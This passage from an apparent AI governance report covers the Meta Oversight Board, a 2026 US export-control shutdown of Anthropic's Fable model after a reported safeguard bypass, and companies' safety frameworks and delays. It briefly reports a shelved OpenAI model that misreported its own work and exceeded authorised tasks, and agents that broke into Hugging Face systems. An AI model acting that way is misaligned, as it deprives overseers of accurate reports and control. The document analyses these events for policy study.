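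The Oversight Board has changed what people can say online. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, describes how the Board persuaded Meta to allow an Iranian protest slogan that can mean either "death to" or "down with" the country's supreme leader. Instagram posts with the slogan then rose by 29 percent across the same set of accounts. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, about 75 percent of which Meta adopted in whole or in part. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Board, and the percentage is the Board's own count, which gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a major change of policy.

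Meta made its biggest policy change without the Board. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech. One of the Board's co-chairs called the changes a surprise, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Board used four open cases to question Meta about the new rules and later criticised them as hasty. Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* reported that Meta declined to commit to any substantive change. By then, a coalition of more than 250 civil society groups had urged the Board's members to resign, so two of the proposed layers were in conflict.

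Funding is another weakness, because an irrevocable trust protects the money Meta has already paid but doesn't guarantee future payments. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, had signalled more cuts and might stop paying after 2028. It also reported that Meta was referring fewer cases. In May, Meta committed another $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*.

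Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies could do better, and want overseers who control their own membership and funding, standards a company can't change for convenience, and published decisions with reasons. They criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for its secrecy and its trustees' one-year terms. The essay in Just Security adds that an AI board must be able to act before harm occurs, since reviewing individual cases afterwards would be too slow.

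These proposals would require developers to give up much more than Meta did. Restoring or removing one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas delaying a frontier model could cost its developer a great deal of money. A board with equivalent powers over Larch could decide whether the developer was right to ban a particular user, but it would have no say over the release. No other social media company has given a board even these modest powers. The OpenAI Foundation's power to halt a release rests on terms that OpenAI agreed with two state attorneys general. A civil society board with the same power would probably need a law or a similar agreement, and would then depend on government for its authority.

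The Board's members also have a stake in the idea. Quartz (2026) reports that the Board has sought work with AI companies, but that Meta has not moved forward with the plan. In October the Board wrote an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

### Unelected groups and their donors

Critics ask why campaign groups should have any special standing when nobody elects them. Whether a group needs a mandate depends on how much power it wants. It doesn't need one to publish a test or give evidence to a legislature, because others can check its facts and ignore its advice. To block a release, however, it needs a mandate, and the people who grant that mandate must be able to withdraw it.

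The essay in Just Security calls for overseers who answer only to the public interest, but that would leave no one able to dismiss them. The Oversight Board now chooses its own new members, which protects it from Meta but also means that users can't remove them. Many judges are unelected too, but they mostly apply laws written by legislators whom the public elects, and Meta's users had no comparable say in its rules. A legislature could make such a board more accountable by setting its powers and requiring it to seek a new mandate every few years.

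Dependence on a few donors is harder to deal with. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro list sustainable resources among the things civil society still needs to protect its independence. Even if a group's test results are sound, a donor can influence which tests it runs, and outsiders rarely learn about the ones it didn't run. The Just Security essay suggests an industry-wide fund, like the ones telephone companies pay into to extend services to more people. No single company could then end the work by withdrawing, though whoever distributed the money would gain a good deal of power.

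### The countries left out

Groups that claim to speak for the public may mainly represent people in rich countries. The Just Security article acknowledges that the Oversight Board needs more voices from outside North America and Europe. Governments have the same problem on a larger scale. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. It found that seven countries "are parties to all the sampled AI governance efforts" and that 118 are parties to none.

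| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Africa | 48 of 54 |

No more than seven countries could have joined all the initiatives, because one was a statement by ministers of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies. The figure of 118 is more informative because it shows that most poorer countries had no part in the agreements that richer ones were making among themselves. But the count left out regional initiatives, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two resolutions of the UN General Assembly, and the poorer countries may still have had AI policies of their own.

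In July 2026, the UN broadened the discussion by bringing all 193 member states together in Geneva with companies, academics and civil society, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with things such as skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

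More seats for civil society could therefore push the agenda away from what many poorer states want, especially if the groups that can afford to attend come from rich countries. Daugirdas notes that formerly colonized states have consistently put their sovereignty first, and they may not welcome foreign campaigners as representatives of their citizens. Paying for local groups to attend would help, but for now the UN dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

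## Can a government stop a frontier model?

Each of the four views depends partly on whether a government can in fact stop a frontier model. In June 2026 the United States government forced two models off the market and, two weeks later, delayed a third.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. The safeguards mattered because Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

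Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and has invested $13 billion in it since 2023, GeekWire reports. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first, according to Fortune (2026). Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, which he did that day. White House officials asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the agency told them Fable's guardrails could be removed.

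On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source on Anthropic's side who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

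Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Over the next two weeks it trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to catch the behaviour Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

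Anthropic made concessions to get the export controls lifted. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes, ended the licence requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos still remained available only to American organisations that the government had approved, so the government kept a say over who could use it after dropping the legal requirement that had given it that say.

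### What the two sides disputed

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. On the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws. It later reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same flaws.

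Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Anthropic showed Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security. She wrote that what Amazon had found was not a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). In her view, the researchers had only drawn out abilities that defenders need (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that Fable was not uniquely dangerous.

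The NSA and Anthropic could both have been right, because they were answering different questions. The NSA looked at whether someone could get past the guardrails, and Anthropic looked at whether doing so gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic's question matters more when the product has hundreds of millions of users. But officials who had just learned of one bypass had some reason to fear a wider one. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed testing people on flaws that only Mythos had been able to exploit, to see whether those using Fable with the bypass do better than those using older models. The tests Anthropic described on 30 June covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they don't settle whether the bypass gives attackers anything new.

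The two sides also gave different accounts of 12 June. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that nobody had mentioned a national security threat to the company before the 90-minute demand. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the morning asking for a withdrawal without showing their evidence. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the letter contained no specifics.

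Officials may have had other motives. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had got hold of Mythos, although Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which no change to Fable could have achieved. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been fighting Anthropic since February, celebrated the order. There was good reason to suspect revenge, but revenge is less convincing as the whole explanation because the administration soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

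Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process, based on technical facts, for using that power. Fable was recalled three days after its launch, even though, according to Anthropic's statement, the US government had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

### An export rule for a chatbot

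The Commerce Department did not publish the legal basis for its letter. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover information as well as goods (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

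Export controls fit a chatbot badly. A customer who uses Fable never receives its weights, which stay on the servers. They have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. The government could argue instead that some of Fable's answers are controlled technology, because they would help someone carry out a cyberattack. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that those answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and that the Commerce Department has said potential access to technology does not count as a release.

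A judge might have found the order unlawful, but probably not soon. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a court took until late August to set aside a designation from the spring. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with that. In the short run, the government was able to stop a model with a doubtful legal power because the company had to comply before contesting the order.

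### The order that disclaims licensing

The administration already had a plan for reviewing models when it wrote to Anthropic. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June, after weeks of infighting over how strict to make it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. Besides giving the government early access, developers can ask whether a model qualifies and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it first.

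The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing gives developers less protection than it seems to. It doesn't stop agencies from using powers they have under other laws, and another clause expressly preserves those powers. A third clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. An article in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without either a new law or existing statutory authority. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing statutory authority.

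The disclaimer may also matter less than the benchmark, because a later president or Congress could attach legal consequences to the benchmark's results. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes the disclaimer as a firm rejection of an AI regulator modeled on drug regulation, but adds that the order creates an official way to tell when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

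### GPT-5.6 waits for approval

Before the benchmark was due, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

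The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI added that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

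The source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. In OpenAI's own tests, the strongest version, Sol, had not reached the most serious level of cyber risk in the company's safety framework. Outsiders can't tell whether the government disagreed with that result or used a lower threshold.

The finished framework did not make this any clearer. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with invited companies and planned to show it only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a quiet shift in which the question of who may use these models moves from open politics to national security.

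Models with published weights appear to be outside the framework. The companies that make them face fewer hurdles, but some fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed, Fortune (2026) reports. Companies working on open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit them for review.

### Whether this is licensing

The case for calling this de facto licensing rests on the order of events. Anthropic declined to withdraw a model, and within hours the government forced it to. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did, because every developer now knows what may follow a refusal. Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, pointed out in Lawfare in October that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it,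 or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Others reached the same conclusion separately. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the case of GPT-5.6 as settling whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued in June that the United States now had a licensing regime, and that it was the worst kind because officials act arbitrarily and after a model's release.

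Supporters of the administration see the framework as a more formal version of what developers already did. The America First Policy Institute points to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives models to vetted defenders before the public. Anthropic had also given an early version of Mythos only to selected partners. OpenAI described its delay as voluntary, and according to Axios' source the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic. But a company that chooses its own first customers can change the list or the release date when it likes, whereas in June OpenAI could not do either without at least risking a dispute with the government.

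A comparison with an ordinary licence shows how much of the system is missing.

| What a licence usually includes | What frontier developers had in summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | None; the cyber benchmark is classified |
| A deadline for the official answer | None in the executive order |
| A penalty for going ahead without approval | None in the order, but export controls for Anthropic |
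| Protection for an approved product | None; officials had helped test Fable before its launch |
| A route of appeal | None in the order |

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes what the government can demand from the few companies with the most capable closed models. But the term overstates what those companies get in return, since a licence normally comes with stated rules and protects a product that meets them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

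The best evidence against the label would be a case where a developer refused such a request, released its model and faced no consequences, but that did not happen in either of the June cases.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's terms of use

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as one between a customer and a supplier. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Claude, which would have ended Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

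When Anthropic would not give way, Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove it from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

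Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the results so far conflict. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside one supply chain risk designation. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that it did not apply to a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She also found that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

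On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law defines supply chain risk more broadly, including the risk that any person may "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that motive was irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that enforcing restrictions honestly and openly was not the kind of risk that lets the government blacklist a contractor.

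The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work, but the rest of the government can still use it. Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering whether to seek further review.

The majority's reasoning could apply to every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could in principle treat any of them as a supply-chain risk, provided it could show that the refusals might interfere with its work. In June the Commerce Department wanted stronger restrictions on the public's use of Fable, while the Pentagon was in court because it objected to restrictions on the military's use of Claude. These positions are compatible, but a developer has to satisfy both departments, and neither is bound by the other's view of what a safe model is.

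The Pentagon could punish Anthropic, but so far it has not obtained a version of Claude without the two restrictions. It had less need for one because OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the administration moved against Anthropic. A government with several suppliers can drop one that refuses its terms, but it would be in a weaker position if only one company made a model good enough for the job.

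### What the government could not do alone

In June the government stopped Fable about nine hours after its 1 p.m. call. Everyone lost access only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. If developers now build such checks, a similar order might leave Americans using the model. That would defeat the order's purpose if officials feared misuse by anyone, as they seem to have with Fable.

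None of these measures stopped a training run. The Commerce Department acted on models that Anthropic had already released, and OpenAI had finished GPT-5.6 before its preview. The executive order invites, but doesn't require, developers to talk to officials about models still under development. Blocking releases could make dangerous models harder to see. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the Fable order that developers might keep more models in-house and tell the government less about weaknesses. A model can cause harm without a public release, as Anthropic and OpenAI learned from the incidents during their own tests.

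Officials also didn't act on criteria that outsiders could check. Anthropic notes that the industry has no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, so developers don't know which findings to treat as urgent and governments don't know when to act. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. The NSA might have scored it differently, but it and Anthropic would have been arguing about the same measure. The plan's weakness is that the companies writing the scale are the ones whose products might be recalled.

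The government also depended on companies' expertise at almost every step. Amazon found the weakness and Anthropic designed the repair, though the NSA had the skill to confirm the weakness itself. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre then examined the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had led to the shutdown, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials needed Anthropic's help to decide when to switch the model back on, though not to switch it off.

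### Governments without jurisdiction

Britain had some of the best testers in the world, and its AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. But Britain had no say in the American order, which shut the institute out along with every other foreign user, as Mowshowitz complained.

If the British government had been alarmed in June and the American government had not, Britain could have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, stopped buying it, or passed a law against offering it in Britain. The European Union could have gone further by using its powers under the AI Act. But neither could have made a Californian company switch the model off for Americans. A foreign ban would also have been unlikely to cause a global shutdown by accident, as the American one did, because developers can sort users by country much more easily than by nationality. Anthropic already bars use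 of its products from within China.

An alternative supplier may be the smaller countries' best protection against losing access to an American model. After the shutdown, the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to rely more on models with published weights. However, alternative suppliers don't help these countries stop a dangerous model, and they make it harder for anyone else to stop one.

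The United States is in much the same position with Chinese models. A source told Axios that the US framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly leaves models alone once developers have openly released them, and any limits on Americans' use of Chinese models are a separate dispute.

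If Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, came from a company in Hangzhou that had published its weights, a letter like the one of 12 June would achieve very little. The US government could bar its own agencies from using Larch, press American cloud providers not to host it, and tighten controls on the chips needed to build a successor, but people who had already downloaded Larch would still have it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work against open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

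## Do companies keep safety promises that cost them?

Governments leave most decisions about a frontier model to its developer, so the developer's own promises are often the main restraint on it. The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating what safeguards a company will apply if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. A promise is easy to keep when it requires no sacrifice, so the useful evidence comes from cases where keeping one would mean giving up money, time or competitive position. There were few such cases before the summer of 2026.

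### From threshold to decision

Under a framework, the company names a capability it considers dangerous, tests whether a model has it, applies safeguards if it does, and then decides whether to go ahead.

Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, followed the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. One of the policy's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. If tests suggested that Larch could do this, the developer would add classifiers that block dangerous requests, exempt only trusted users, pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and protect the weights against theft. The chief executive and a designated safety official would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. If their argument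 for accepting it relied heavily on rival models being risky anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google's framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

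Testing whether a model has crossed a safety threshold can involve a lot of judgement, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

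METR's estimate seems to match the threshold, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. The policy covers capabilities overall, and its baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

### What the companies changed

All three companies have revised their frameworks several times, and not always in the same direction.

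| Company | Weakened or dropped | Strengthened or added |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full evaluations every six months instead of three (2024); protection against sophisticated insiders (2025); the promise to meet its safety standard whatever rivals do (2026) | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases; the trust's power to approve the reviewers (2026) |
| OpenAI | The ban on releasing models above "medium" risk; persuasion as a tracked risk (2025) | Clearer risk categories; more attention to misaligned models used inside the company (2025) |
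| Google | No clear weakening in the April 2026 update | Harmful manipulation as a risk (2025); new capability levels and stronger security (2026) |

Some of these changes were smaller than they sound. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), but that rule measured risk after safeguards, and the new one still requires safeguards for a model with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it thought the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the earlier version had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their beliefs. Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

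Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

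Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. It will wait for a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also wait if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, when delaying would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

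OpenAI has a similar escape clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Google wrote in the February 2025 version of its safety framework that it might adopt some measures only if others did too.

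A company that often revises its safety policy is not necessarily acting in bad faith. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared these policies to early versions of software, which a company releases, finds faults in and improves. Waiting for risk assessments like those nuclear plants have could take decades. On this view, a developer that never changed its framework would probably not be learning much.

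The timing of some revisions is harder to excuse. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied its security standard to a new model, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risks the standard addressed. That may be right, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's next requirement if it changed the last one just before having to meet it.

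*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The rewrite makes Anthropic more predictable, but it also lets the company keep its commitments while doing less.

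### How companies scored against earlier promises

Several studies have compared companies' conduct with their public promises, although the main ones predate the events of 2026.

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping users recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

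A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. The low score therefore shows that the public couldn't check whether these 11 companies had protected their weights, not that the weights were unprotected.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published frameworks, some of which came out after the deadline. Publishing was the easier part of the promise. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted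 its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. The scores measure the quality of the frameworks, so a low score doesn't mean that a company fails to follow its own.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, asks independent experts to grade companies more broadly. Its December 2025 index used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute's position on AI may have influenced what it chose to measure, though the graders came from outside.

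None of these scores separates the promises that were expensive to keep from the others. A company can earn most of the marks by publishing documents and running tests it would have wanted anyway.

### Promises that cost something

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the best examples of a company accepting a cost for safety. It had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, it announced that Astra had not met the company's safety and alignment standards. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

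OpenAI gave up an important launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Internal tests found that Astra did not always report accurately what it had done and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

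Still, safety and profit were less opposed here than they might seem. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost weeks rather than the whole product. The episode is good evidence that safety staff can delay a release when a model has visible faults. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that was dangerous in some rarer way.

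OpenAI had also slowed its training in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The framework requires safeguards for a "Critical" model to be in place during development, so this pause is closer to the framework's purpose than the decision to withhold Astra was. Astra was reportedly withheld because of deception and unauthorised actions, which are not among the three capabilities the framework tracks.

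In the same month, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring all internal uses in which models could operate tools. The company acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

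Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing the initial training of its next model from November to January, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dario Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay.

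A six-week delay is a real sacrifice if, as Amodei says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. The delay is also some evidence against the earlier reading of Anthropic's prospectus as meaning it would never slow down alone. But outsiders can't easily tell how much of that time Anthropic would have needed anyway to fix its systems, and as of early December, the company had not yet reached its January date.

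Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei has suggested that a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it might accept if every company had to wait.

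Anthropic kept its terms of use even after the Pentagon blacklisted it. But companies have also broken promises that were expensive to keep. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month.

Companies have only partly kept other promises. In September 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. By early December, Mowshowitz found in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some access to protect their intellectual property.

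### Why a company may not slow down alone

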